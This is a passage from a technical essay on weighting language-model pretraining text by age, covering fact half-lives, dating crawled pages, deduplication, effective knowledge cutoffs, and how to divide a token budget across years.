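Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, applied the same approach to facts, with the aim of ranking them in retrieval. The method predicts τ from two properties of a fact. Velocity, v, is how often someone records the fact, and volatility, σ, is how much its value differs from one record to the next. Software measures that difference by converting each value into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for values with similar meanings. The prediction is

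τ = exp(θ₀ + θ₁v + θ₂σ + θ₃vσ)

where the θs are numbers estimated from the data. Nurses measure blood pressure often and get different readings, so each reading has a short life. A laboratory may test a tumour for a particular mutation only once, but the result can remain current for years. A rule based on velocity alone could mistake such a rarely mentioned fact for an unimportant one.

The θs vary at three levels. The top level groups relations that behave alike, the next adjusts for context (such as intensive care or an outpatient clinic), and the last adjusts for the individual patient or article. Each level starts from the estimates of the level above and relies more on its own data as they accumulate. For example, a new patient in intensive care starts with the rates estimated for intensive care.

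Karhade's Wikipedia data consist of 11,157 values from 107 articles. Newer values had replaced 68% of the values. The table shows the six groups with enough replacements to fit a curve. The half-lives in the last column follow from Karhade's fitted τ and κ.

| Type of content | Share replaced | Median recorded life, days | κ | Half-life on the fitted curve, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sentences | 90% | 48 | 0.35 | 64 |
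| Main article content | 81% | 80 | 0.33 | 190 |
| Moderately volatile content | 70% | 41 | 0.23 | 300 |
| Reference material | 67% | 95 | 0.25 | 600 |
| Slow-changing content | 61% | 262 | 0.26 | 840 |
| Highly volatile content | 56% | 63 | 0.17 | 1,340 |

The "highly volatile" content has a median recorded life of 63 days, but its fitted half-life is the longest in the table, at almost four years. Censoring probably explains most of the difference, because 44% of those values were still current. For lead sentences, where only 10% were still current, the two figures are close.

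The fitted half-lives may be too long. Karhade's formula adds a survival term each time someone records the same value again. If a value is confirmed at one, two and three years and replaced at five, the formula counts four separate survivals instead of a single five-year lifetime. This makes frequently checked facts look more durable than they are.

These half-lives also measure changes in wording as much as changes in knowledge. Some of the articles are about DNA, the speed of light and Albert Einstein, subjects whose basic facts do not change every two months. Editors often reword an opening sentence without changing what it asserts, and a large enough rewording counts as a supersession.

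The medical data are 399,956 values for 1,163 patients, all simulated by a program called Synthea. κ was between 0.26 and 0.64 in nine of the ten groups and 1.48 in the tenth, chemotherapy drugs. Karhade attributes the higher value to treatment courses that end on a fixed schedule. That is plausible, but the group contains only 64 values, with a median life of under a day, and giving a dose is an event rather than a fact that goes out of date. The results also partly reflect how Synthea's designers programmed illness and treatment, so they are weak evidence about real patients.

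### Whether old facts really become safer

Karhade interprets a κ below 1 as the Lindy effect, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. But a collection can show this pattern even if no individual fact in it becomes less likely to go out of date as it ages.

In the earlier mixture, half the items are software notes with a half-life of 2 years, and half are engineering principles with a half-life of 30 years. Each group has a constant hazard, and the average of the two starts at 0.18 a year. After ten years, almost all the notes are out of date, and the average hazard of the items still current is 0.035 a year. The average falls by four fifths because the short-lived items go out of date first.

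The same happens whenever the hazards differ. If each fact has its own constant hazard λ, then the average among facts surviving to age t changes at the rate

dh/dt = −Var(λ among the survivors at age t)

A variance cannot be negative, so the average hazard falls until all the surviving facts have the same λ. A Weibull curve fitted to the whole collection will therefore tend to have a κ below 1.

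Karhade's test data show the effect. For one artificial set of facts, designed to imitate things like current treatments, Karhade set κ to 1.2, so the facts became more likely to change as they aged. Fitting each of three contexts separately gave κ values of 1.15 to 1.24. Fitting them together gave 0.90, which would wrongly suggest that the facts became less likely to change. The Wikipedia groups mix far more varied material, so their low κ values are not good evidence that individual facts become less likely to change as they age.

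Mixing may not fully explain why κ is below 1. Spinellis and colleagues fitted each software project separately and still found κ below 1 in all of them, so differences between projects cannot be the whole cause, although lines within a project also differ. In Gurov's data, the hazard for a line was 12.5 times as high in a fast-changing project (90th percentile) as in a slow-changing one (10th percentile).

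Which explanation is right affects how a developer should use the pooled curve. If the developer knows only that a fact has lasted eight years, the curve gives a reasonable forecast, because the fact's age is evidence that it belongs to a durable type. The curve can mislead when the type is known. For example, if notes about software calls have the same chance of going out of date every year, one that has lasted eight years is no more likely to stay current than a new one. Some facts do not follow any smooth curve. The holder of football's World Cup normally keeps the title for four years and then may lose it on a single day.

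### Predicting which facts will change

Half-lives for separate relations would avoid much of this mixing, but few researchers have published them. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, tested 322 questions that people had typed into a search engine, deliberately chosen because their answers depend on time. The answers to 157 of them changed between 2018 and 2021, which implies a half-life of about three years for this set if the hazard is constant.

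They also trained language models to predict how long a fact would last, using durations from 70 Wikidata relations. The predictions were within three years of the true duration for 65% of the search questions, compared with 11% when guessing the average duration. The mean error was more than eight years, so the other 35% must have been wrong by well over a decade on average. Each duration in the training data ran from the start of one answer to the start of the next, which leaves out answers that were still current and biases the predictions towards short durations.

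The relation alone is often not enough to predict how long a fact will stay current. Shrinivasan and Razniewski observed that footballers tend to change clubs every year early in their careers and every three or four years later on. They trained models to identify which players had moved between 2017 and 2020. They scored the models by F1, which accounts for both missed moves and false alarms and is about 0.5 for guessing. A model using only a player's age scored 0.75, while one using the text of his Wikipedia article scored 0.83. For the head coaches of football clubs, article text gave a score of only 0.64. However, the articles dated from the end of the period, and the model learned to rely on words such as "2018" and "contract", so it was partly detecting moves that had already happened.

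Language models may be able to help sort changeable facts from unchangeable ones. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) found consistent differences between the two in the confidence and internal representations of six models. A developer could use these differences to make a first guess at whether a relation with no dated history is changeable.

Facts often change together, so an estimated half-life is less certain than it would be if each fact changed independently. An election can replace a whole cabinet in a day, so a half-life based on ten thousand ministers may depend on only a few dozen elections. One software release can change hundreds of function calls. When Gurov allowed for correlation between the lifetimes of code lines in the same project, the margins of error on the estimated effects of a line's features became 2.4 to 19 times as wide.

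### Why a document has no single half-life

A training document usually contains several types of fact. In Karhade's Wikipedia articles, editors had replaced 92% of the lead sentences and 65% of the section summaries, but only 37% of the entries in the fact boxes and none of the category labels. Much of that was rewording, but facts on the same page also go out of date at different rates. On a football club's page, the coach's name needs updating more often than the year the club was founded.

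Suppose such a page contains twenty facts. Twelve are durable, five have a half-life of five years, and three have a half-life of one year. If the facts change independently, the probability that every fact on the page is still current halves every three months. But the share of facts that are current never falls below 60%, so that share has no half-life. If a developer halved the page's weight every three months, the weight would fall to a sixteenth after a year, when about 89% of the facts would still be current.

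## Dating training text and measuring what its age costs a model

Weighting documents by age requires a date for each one. For most web pages in a training corpus, the only recorded date is the day a crawler fetched the page, which can be many years after someone wrote it. A wrong date gives a document the wrong weight, so developers need reliable dates before they can measure how much a model's performance suffers from old text or decide how much of it to use.

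### Three dates for one page

Suppose a match report written in December 2019 names James Borrego as the Hornets' coach, and a crawler fetches the page in June 2026. The statement about Borrego also has a period of validity, from when he took the job until he lost it. As of December 2026, with a half-life of two years, the page would get a weight of 0.84 by its crawl date and 0.09 by its writing date.

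Facts on the same page can stay true for different lengths of time, so developers usually have to rely on the date the page was written. That date can make a page seem more or less current than it is. A tutorial written this year may still use the outdated `torch.lstsq` because its writer copied an older tutorial. An account of the Battle of Waterloo from 1990 may have nothing out of date in it.

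News sites usually record the writing date in a page's hidden metadata. *ReGKG-2025* (2026), a reconstruction of a missing stretch of a global news index, takes its dates from this metadata. It dates 84.3% of articles to the minute and the rest to the day, which is precise enough for half-lives measured in years. More seriously, a web archive had captured 2.9% of the articles before their supposed time of publication, because either the software extracted the wrong date or the page had changed since the capture. If a site changes the date on a 2016 article to 2026, weighting by a two-year half-life gives the article 32 times the weight it should have.

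When a crawler finds an article soon after publication, the crawl date is nearly as good as the publication date. In *ReGKG-2025*, the median delay between the two was 1.2 hours for Common Crawl. But that index covers less than three weeks of news, and crawlers also pick up articles that have been online for years. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable collection of 1.3 billion Common Crawl news articles, warns users that crawl times may not match publication dates.

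Pages without metadata are harder to date, since even the first capture shows only that the page existed by then. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) compared each copy of a Wikipedia article in a training corpus with monthly versions from the article's public edit history. They counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, and gave the copy the date of the closest version if the changes came to less than 20% of the copy's length. Few other websites keep such a complete edit history.

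### What a new crawl contains

Common Crawl separates addresses its crawler is visiting for the first time from those it visited in an earlier crawl. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, report that roughly 30–40% of the addresses in the crawls they used, from March 2024 to June 2025, were new. The share varies a good deal between crawls. It works out at 36% in Common Crawl's *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025), 23% in the June 2026 crawl and 33% in Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

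These are shares of web addresses, so they are a poor measure of how much of the text is new. An address visited for the first time may hold an article from 2009, and a revisited one may hold a home page that someone rewrote the day before.

The crawler's schedule creates a further bias. Common Crawl (2026) explains that the crawler estimates how often each page changes and returns less and less often to pages that rarely change. A page containing a proof might therefore appear in a 2016 crawl and then not again for years, even though it is still online and correct. Weighting by crawl date would give such pages less weight because they hadn't needed changes.

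The range of sites that Common Crawl covers also changes. Common Crawl's *January 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017) announced the addition of all accessible pages within two links of the million domains ranked highest by the company Alexa. Thomas and colleagues looked for the effect in three filtered corpora built from Common Crawl. In 2017 the number of distinct hosts doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, and the mix of subjects changed more sharply than in any other year. Some of the difference between a model trained on 2016 pages and one trained on 2018 pages therefore comes from a decision about what to crawl. The expansion also makes first-capture dates less useful for dating pages, because many pages first captured in 2017 were probably much older.

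Language models have also been writing or editing more of the web's text since late 2022. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran detection software on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. They corrected for the software's errors partly by testing it on pages from before 2022, which should contain almost no AI-generated text. The share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% in August 2026. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

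Recency weighting therefore increases the share of machine-written text in a corpus. At the growth rates Visokay and colleagues found, a corpus combining equal-sized snapshots from every August between 2019 and 2026 would have such text on about 7% of its pages. Weighting the snapshots with a two-year half-life would raise the share to about 13%. Filtering could lower both figures, since the share in August 2026 was 11.6% on the best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected.

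Machine-written text also weakens the link between a page's writing date and the age of its facts. If a chatbot with a 2024 training cutoff writes a page in 2026 without searching the web, the page's facts may be two years old.

### How deduplication can keep the wrong version

Common Crawl fetches many pages repeatedly, and other sites copy them, so developers try to remove duplicates. One widely used method, MinHash, estimates how many short runs of words two pages share. In FineWeb, the larger corpus from which FineWeb-Edu comes, the runs are five words long. The method groups pages that are similar enough and keeps one from each group.

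Pages that differ in a single important fact are almost certain to count as duplicates. A 500-word page contains 496 overlapping runs of five words. If an editor replaces one word in the middle, such as a coach's surname, only five of those runs change. The old and new versions share 491 of the 501 different runs found in either, which makes them 98% similar. Unless the developer adds a rule about dates, which version stays depends on chance or processing order. With nine yearly versions and a random choice, the newest would survive one time in nine.

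Keeping the latest capture works only for versions at the same address, where a later crawl date means a later version. A copy on another site may reproduce an article as it stood in 2016 even if the crawler fetched it yesterday.

Deduplication also misses many copies. Cheng and colleagues found two documents in the C4 corpus that differed only in spaces and line breaks, even though its designers had removed repeated three-sentence passages. RedPajama, another public corpus, contained exact duplicates even after its designers had removed repeated paragraphs. The surviving copies give a page unintended extra weight.

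According to Öncel and colleagues, FineWeb's designers removed duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots, because removing them everywhere made the trained models worse. When they did remove them everywhere, the remaining text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords than the text they had removed. Because FineWeb keeps duplicates between snapshots, a page that stays online through ten snapshots can appear in the corpus ten times, in whatever versions the crawler found.

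### Why effective cutoffs fall behind stated ones

Old copies affect which version of a page a model learns best. To measure this, Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version and averaged the results by month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

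The results depended on how many copies of each version were in the training data. Models trained on the Pile, a public collection of 22 sources, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Pile's own copy of Wikipedia, which its designers had included three times. Cheng and colleagues also tested a model trained on the Pile with duplicates removed. Its effective cutoff was earlier because older versions from the web made up a larger share of its Wikipedia text.

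RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model fitted versions from mid-2019 best, so its effective cutoff was nearly four years earlier than that copy. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data were versions from before 2023, and most of those came from web crawls. FalconRW's designers excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies of its articles on other sites remained in the data and gave the model an effective cutoff of about January 2020.

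The same test on *New York Times* articles gave a different result. The models tested had training data ending in 2020, and their perplexity began to rise early that year, as their stated cutoffs would predict. A news article normally isn't revised after publication, so there are no older versions to outnumber the current one. Effective cutoffs are therefore most likely to be earlier than stated ones for pages that people revise, such as encyclopedia articles and software manuals.

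The method compares the wording of whole passages, so asking the model about facts is a more direct test. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a test of two sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 18 recurring facts, each phrased in three ways. The training data ended around 2023, but many of the answers were correct only for an earlier year, so a model can be up to date on one fact and years behind on another.

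Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) tested many more models in *LLMLagBench* by asking them 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. They scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find the dates at which a model's average score changed abruptly. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Dates at which scores dropped |
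|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | February 2023 and September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | February 2023 and January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

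Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 for later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model whose score drops twice may have been trained mainly on data up to the date of the first drop, then given a smaller update.

That explanation is doubtful for the earlier drop. In the full results, at least eleven models from nine companies show their first drop in the same eight days of February 2023, and so many companies probably didn't end their main training data in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or something may have changed in the web data that all the companies use. The later drops come at different times in different models, so they are better evidence of when each model's knowledge ends.

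Even from accurately dated data, a model would learn less about the last few months before its cutoff than about earlier periods. People continue to write about an event for years, so a corpus collected in 2025 has far more pages about a 2021 election than about one held the month before collection.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge can also extend a few months past its stated cutoff. The developer may give the cutoff for pretraining only, and data collected later from users can contain information about more recent events. If a model's parameters don't change after release, its release date is the only safe upper limit on how recent its knowledge can be.

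### Measuring the cost with a grid of years

To measure how much older training text hurts a model's performance, researchers can train a separate model on text from each year and test every model on text from every year. The results form a grid with training years as rows and test years as columns. Each entry, L(s, t), is the loss of the model trained on year s and tested on year t, where loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

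Raw losses are misleading because some years' text is easier to predict. Thomas and colleagues therefore subtract the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

This is the excess loss. The table uses invented figures to show why the subtraction matters, with the excess loss in brackets.

| Training year | Tested on 2016 | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
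| 2016 | 3.00 (0) | 2.99 (0.05) | 2.98 (0.14) |
| 2020 | 3.03 (0.03) | 2.94 (0) | 2.90 (0.06) |
| 2024 | 3.06 (0.06) | 2.97 (0.03) | 2.84 (0) |

On 2024 text, a model trained on text from that year reaches a loss of 2.84, and the 2016 model's loss is 0.14 higher. This excess loss is equivalent to a 15% higher perplexity. The 2016 model's raw losses alone don't reveal it, because they are slightly lower on 2024 text than on 2016 text. In the opposite direction, the 2024 model has an excess loss of 0.06 on 2016 text, or about 6% in perplexity.

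Real web text may well have become easier to predict in this way. Thomas and colleagues found that documents in all three of their corpora grew longer and more compressible over the years. They also averaged the document embeddings for each year. By the end of the period, the average within a single corpus had moved about as far as the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013. The quality scores used to filter the corpora stayed fairly stable, so changes in filtering probably don't explain the drift.

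Thomas and colleagues trained models with 411 million parameters on single years of text, covering 2013–2025 for FineWeb-Edu, 2013–2022 for DCLM-Baseline and 2013–2024 for Nemotron-CC. Every model had the same design and processed 8.2 billion tokens, so the year of the text was the main difference between models for the same corpus. In all three corpora, excess loss was lowest when the training and test years were close together and rose smoothly as the gap between them grew. For the same gap, excess loss was larger when a model trained on older text was tested on newer text than the other way round.

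The smooth rise suits a gradual decay function better than a sharp age limit, because text does not suddenly become less useful at any particular age. The asymmetry also favours newer text, since a model can learn a good deal about how people wrote in 2016 from a 2024 crawl, but a 2016 crawl contains nothing written in 2024.

However, that comparison dates text by when it was crawled, and newer crawls contain old pages. Some of the asymmetry probably arises because 2024 models were trained directly on text from 2016. If researchers sorted text by when it was written instead, the penalty for testing newer models on older text might be larger.

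Repeated pages could also make nearby years look more alike than they are. FineWeb-Edu keeps copies of the same page from different snapshots, and neighbouring years probably share more pages than distant ones. Each model was trained on only about 8% of an average year's text in that corpus, which limits the effect, but a page that the crawler fetched several times in a year was more likely to be sampled.

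An earlier experiment gives a better idea of how much older training data raises a model's loss. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) sorted three collections of text by publication date and trained two models for each. One model's training data ended in September 2017. The other had the same amount of data but included text from 2018 and 2019, the years when all the test documents were published. The last column of the table converts the models' perplexities into excess loss.

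| Collection | Up-to-date model's training text from 2018–2019 | Perplexity, up-to-date model | Perplexity, older model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 0.06 |
| arXiv abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 0.08 |
| CustomNews | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 0.15 |

The gap widened over the two test years in every collection. It was also larger where the up-to-date model was trained on more text from those years, though the collections differ in other ways. For WMT, about one in sixteen of the up-to-date model's training documents came from the test years, and the model still had a clear advantage. A developer may therefore be able to benefit from newer text without discarding most of the older text.

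Lazaridou and colleagues found that their larger models lost accuracy over time in the same way as smaller ones, and that a model trained on newer data could outperform one 60% larger trained without it. Perplexity also rose faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle articles, which is direct evidence for setting decay rates by domain, at least within the news.

### Whether fine-tuning repairs an old pretraining date

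Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. If a few thousand recent examples could make up for old pretraining text, developers would have less reason to weight that text by age.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this by rebuilding the C4 corpus from Common Crawl snapshots of different years. They pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version, then fine-tuned each model on the same task data, so any consistent difference in the results had to come from pretraining. The five tasks with dated examples came from fields including news and social media.

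Longpre and colleagues found that models did worse when the test data came from either before or after their pretraining data, and that the effect was stronger in a model with 1.5 billion parameters than in one with 20 million. Even substantial fine-tuning didn't remove it, probably because fine-tuning mainly teaches a model what kind of answer to give, and its examples mention only a small fraction of the names and events that pretraining covers. The effect also makes it harder to compare old and new models fairly, because a test from 2018 favours a model whose pretraining text dates from about then.

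Other studies have found tasks on which age hardly matters. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) chose tasks whose correct answers don't change with time. They distinguished deterioration, in which a fixed model does worse on later text than on earlier text, from adaptation, in which a model trained on newer examples does better on the later text. Models deteriorated on only some of the tasks, but newer training examples helped on all of them. A developer could therefore see no decline in a model's scores and still miss an improvement that newer data would bring.

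*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models in Social Media* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) tested models on five Twitter tasks. Accuracy fell on later posts for recognizing names, working out whom or what a name referred to, and detecting hate speech. It didn't fall significantly for classifying a post's topic or sentiment. This makes sense because the names in the news change from month to month, while words like "love" and "awful" keep their meaning.

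They also found that continued pretraining on text from the test period did not make the models better at handling the change. This seems to contradict Longpre and colleagues, but they changed the whole pretraining corpus, while continued pretraining normally adds a much smaller amount of text to a model already trained on older data. Newer text may help when it makes up most of what a model learns from but have little effect when added late. The studies also used different tasks, so they don't settle how much newer text a model needs.

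### Why perplexity can rise when no fact is wrong

Excess loss measures how much the text has changed, and text can change while every fact in it stays the same. The mathematics shows this most clearly for an ideal model, one that learns the exact probabilities p of its training year. Its loss on year t is

L(s, t) = H(p_t) + KL(p_t ‖ p_s)

H(p_t), the entropy of year t, measures how unpredictable that year's text is, and equals the loss of an ideal model trained on it. KL(p_t ‖ p_s), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from using year s's probabilities to predict year t's text. Both terms depend only on the probabilities of the text, not on whether it is true.

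Suppose that at a certain point in a sentence, a new term had a probability of 0.1% in the old text and has a probability of 10% in the new. The other words keep their relative frequencies. A model trained on the old text has an excess loss at that point of

0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) = 0.37

A model trained on the new text and tested on the old has an excess loss of only 0.10. People have started to mention something more often, but no earlier statement has become false. The example also suggests another reason for the asymmetry in the grid. Failing to expect a word that has become common raises the loss much more than expecting a word that has become rare.

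New words are especially hard for an older model to predict. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that were frequent in the test news but rare or absent in the older model's training text, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The older model's perplexity was about 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. Perplexity was 695 at a word's first appearance in an article but 76 at its second if the first was still in the model's context window, because the model could copy the word without any prior information about the event.

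They also sorted the losses by part of speech. Perplexity rose fastest on proper nouns and numbers, where outdated facts are most likely to appear, but common nouns contributed most to the overall increase because there are so many of them. Much of the increase therefore comes from changes in what people write about and how they phrase it.

Changes in crawling and authorship add to the measured excess loss in the same way. If machine-written explanations of algebra become common, a model trained on older algebra pages will have a higher excess loss on the new ones, even though the algebra is identical. A developer who took that loss as evidence that the facts had been superseded would give mathematics too short a half-life and reduce the weight of pages that are still correct. A developer could also give a domain too long a half-life, because a changed fact such as a new coach's name barely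 affects perplexity. To tell whether a domain's facts are going out of date, a developer needs questions with dated answers as well as the grid.

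## Setting the share of old and new text in pretraining

Once the documents have dates, a developer can decide how much of the training budget should go to text of each age. The budget is the number of tokens the model will process in training. Developers usually set it in advance, so giving more tokens to this year's text leaves fewer for older text.

### Choosing a decay function

The simplest decay function is a hard window, which gives every document younger than some limit a weight of 1 and drops the rest. Exponential decay halves the weight every h years, so w(a) = 2^(−a/h). A power law such as w(a) = 1/(1 + a/s) also reaches one half at age s, but it falls more and more slowly after that. A developer can also add a floor f to exponential decay:

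w(a) = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−a/h)

The table compares these functions for a five-year window, with h and s both set to 2 years and a floor of 0.1.

| Age, years | Hard window | Exponential | Power law | Exponential with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0 | practically 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

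A hard window makes sense where everything changed on a known date, such as when a new version of a programming language broke old code. Elsewhere it is difficult to justify, because excess loss rises smoothly with age.

A power law suits a domain that mixes many lifetimes, because the average hazard in such a mixture falls with age. If the hazards follow a gamma distribution, the average survival curve is exactly a power law, (1 + a/s)^(−p).

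A decay function with a floor suits documents that mix durable knowledge with facts that change. On the football club's page described earlier, the share of facts that are still current never falls below 60%, which matches the shape of a decay function with a floor of 0.6.

### Keeping each domain's share fixed

If all documents are sampled from one pool, weighting by age also changes how much of each subject the model sees, as a side effect. Suppose a corpus has mathematics spread evenly over the last twenty years and code spread evenly over the last five. A two-year half-life for both gives mathematics an average weight of 0.17 and code an average weight of 0.56. In Dolma 3 Mix, where code has 6.9% of the tokens and mathematics 2.6%, these weights would reduce mathematics from 38% of the size of code to 11%.

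Giving each domain its own half-life doesn't solve the problem by itself, and can reverse it. If code and mathematics data covered the same ten years, with a half-life of 2 years for code and 700 for mathematics, the average weight would be 0.33 for code and almost 1 for mathematics. Code would shrink by two thirds relative to mathematics only because it changes quickly, which is a poor reason to train a model on less of it.

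The solution is to choose each domain's share M first and use age only to divide the tokens within the domain. If document i in domain d has weight w(i) and a length of t(i) tokens, its share of the budget is

share(i) = M(d) × w(i)t(i) / Σ w(j)t(j)

where the sum covers every document j in the domain. Extra tokens for new code then come only from old code.

Some evidence suggests that accidentally shrinking a domain can hurt a model's performance. Longpre and colleagues removed one group of sources at a time from the Pile and retrained their 1.5-billion-parameter model. Removing books, 7% of the data, lowered the model's average score on question-answering tests by 2.7%, and removing Common Crawl, 27% of the data, lowered it by 4.8%. But removing academic papers or discussion sites did no harm on average, so not every domain needs the same protection.

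Normalizing within domains works only if each domain is narrow enough for a single half-life to describe it. Three quarters of Dolma 3 Mix comes from Common Crawl, which contains both sports reports and mathematical proofs, so a developer would first have to sort the web pages by subject. Thomas and colleagues did this with a classifier from the Olmo 3 project when they tracked changes in the web's subject mix. For work that crosses domains, such as a physics result applied in machine learning, *ANML* suggests a weighted average of the domains' decay functions but does not test the idea.

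### Dividing a budget of 500 billion tokens

Suppose a domain has ten yearly slices of 100 billion tokens each, aged 0 to 9 years, and a training budget of 500 billion tokens. A uniform shuffle would draw 50 billion tokens from each slice. With a half-life of two years, the weights run from 1 for the newest slice to 0.044 for the oldest and sum to 3.31. The newest slice therefore gets 1/3.31 of the budget, or 30%, while the oldest gets 1.3%. The newest slice's share is 151 billion tokens, so the model makes about 1.5 passes over it.

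The table gives the number of tokens drawn from each slice, in billions, for this half-life, for the same half-life with a floor of 0.1, and for a half-life of 30 years.

| Age of slice, years | h = 2 | h = 2, floor 0.1 | h = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 151 | 126 | 55 |
| 1 | 107 | 93 | 54 |
| 2 | 76 | 69 | 53 |
| 3 | 53 | 53 | 52 |
| 4 | 38 | 41 | 50 |
| 5 | 27 | 33 | 49 |
| 6 | 19 | 27 | 48 |
| 7 | 13 | 23 | 47 |
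| 8 | 9 | 20 | 46 |
| 9 | 7 | 18 | 45 |
| Effective number of slices | 5.5 | 6.8 | 10.0 |

The last row is (Σw)² / Σw², a standard measure of the information a weighted sample keeps. It equals the number of equally weighted slices that would give an equally precise average. By this measure, a half-life of two years makes the corpus more up to date but loses nearly half of it.

The floor raises the effective number of slices to 6.8. It is equivalent to spreading a quarter of the budget evenly over all ten years and allocating the rest by exponential decay. With a half-life of 30 years, the newest slice gets only 1.2 times as many tokens as the oldest, so a developer would lose little by ignoring age in a domain that changes this slowly.

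Even with a floor, a particular page can still be left out of the training data. If a lemma survives on only one page in the oldest slice, that page has a 7% chance of being included without the floor, 18% with it and 50% under a uniform shuffle. To be certain of keeping a document, the developer has to put it on a list of documents that are always included.

### What it costs to repeat new text

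The number of passes over a slice is its share of the training tokens times the token budget, divided by the size of the slice. With a budget of 2 trillion tokens instead of 500 billion, the two-year half-life would require six passes over the newest slice, while a uniform shuffle would make two passes over everything.

Some corpora are large enough to favor new text without repeating it. *SwaFlow* reports that a run of 2 trillion tokens uses only 32% of the web text in its version of Dolma 3 Mix. If that web text were divided equally among ten years, weighting it with a two-year half-life would sample the newest year at three times the uniform rate, which is still slightly less than one full pass through that year's text.

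When text has to be repeated, the first repeat is worth nearly as much as fresh text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared models trained for up to 16 passes over the same text with models trained on fresh text. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

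Recency weighting repeats only part of the data. Chai and Xiong tested this kind of repetition separately by drawing half of the training tokens from a subset that the model saw either twice or eight times. Seeing the subset twice raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte, or about 1% in perplexity if a token averages four bytes. Seeing it eight times raised the loss by 0.022 to 0.034 bits per byte in the smallest and largest models, or about 6–10% in perplexity.

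In the 500-billion-token example with a half-life of two years, about 23% of the training tokens come from text that the model sees twice, so the repetition should do very little harm. Heavier repetition, such as eight passes, could cancel much of the benefit of newer text, since Lazaridou and colleagues' older models had perplexities only about 6–16% higher than the up-to-date ones.

The cost also depends on the size of the model. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty to the usual formula for a model's loss. In its simplest form, the penalty is

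P × R × N/U

where R is the number of extra passes, N the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens and P a constant estimated from the data. An earlier formula, from Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023, assumed that repeats become less and less useful but never do harm. Lovelace and colleagues found that loss rises again after enough passes. Chai and Xiong later used the same quantity, R × N/U, and found that the cost in their own models grew almost in proportion to it.

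This makes small trials misleading, because the newest slice stays the same size as the model grows. When Chai and Xiong trained models on the same billion tokens, loss was lowest after about 15 passes for a model with 127 million parameters, but after about 4 for one with 2 billion. A half-life that works in a small trial could therefore repeat new text too often for the full model. Strong weight decay, which keeps a model's parameters small, might help. Chai and Xiong did not use it, but Lovelace and colleagues found that it reduced the penalty from repetition by about 70%.

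Code is particularly hard to weight by age because it changes quickly but tolerates repetition poorly. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on each of seven sources. After 16 passes, loss on code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while loss on books had not risen. They attribute the difference to code being more predictable than prose. A short half-life for code therefore requires either plenty of recent code or a limit on the number of passes over it.

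If the developer with a budget of 2 trillion tokens allows at most four passes over any slice, the two newest slices get 400 billion tokens each, down from 605 and 428 billion without the limit. Dividing the rest by the same weights raises the third slice from 302 billion to 375 billion and the oldest from 27 billion to 33 billion. Repeats should also be spaced far apart in training. Chai and Xiong found that repeating each block of text several times in a row raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with finishing a full pass before starting the next.

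### How far back to go

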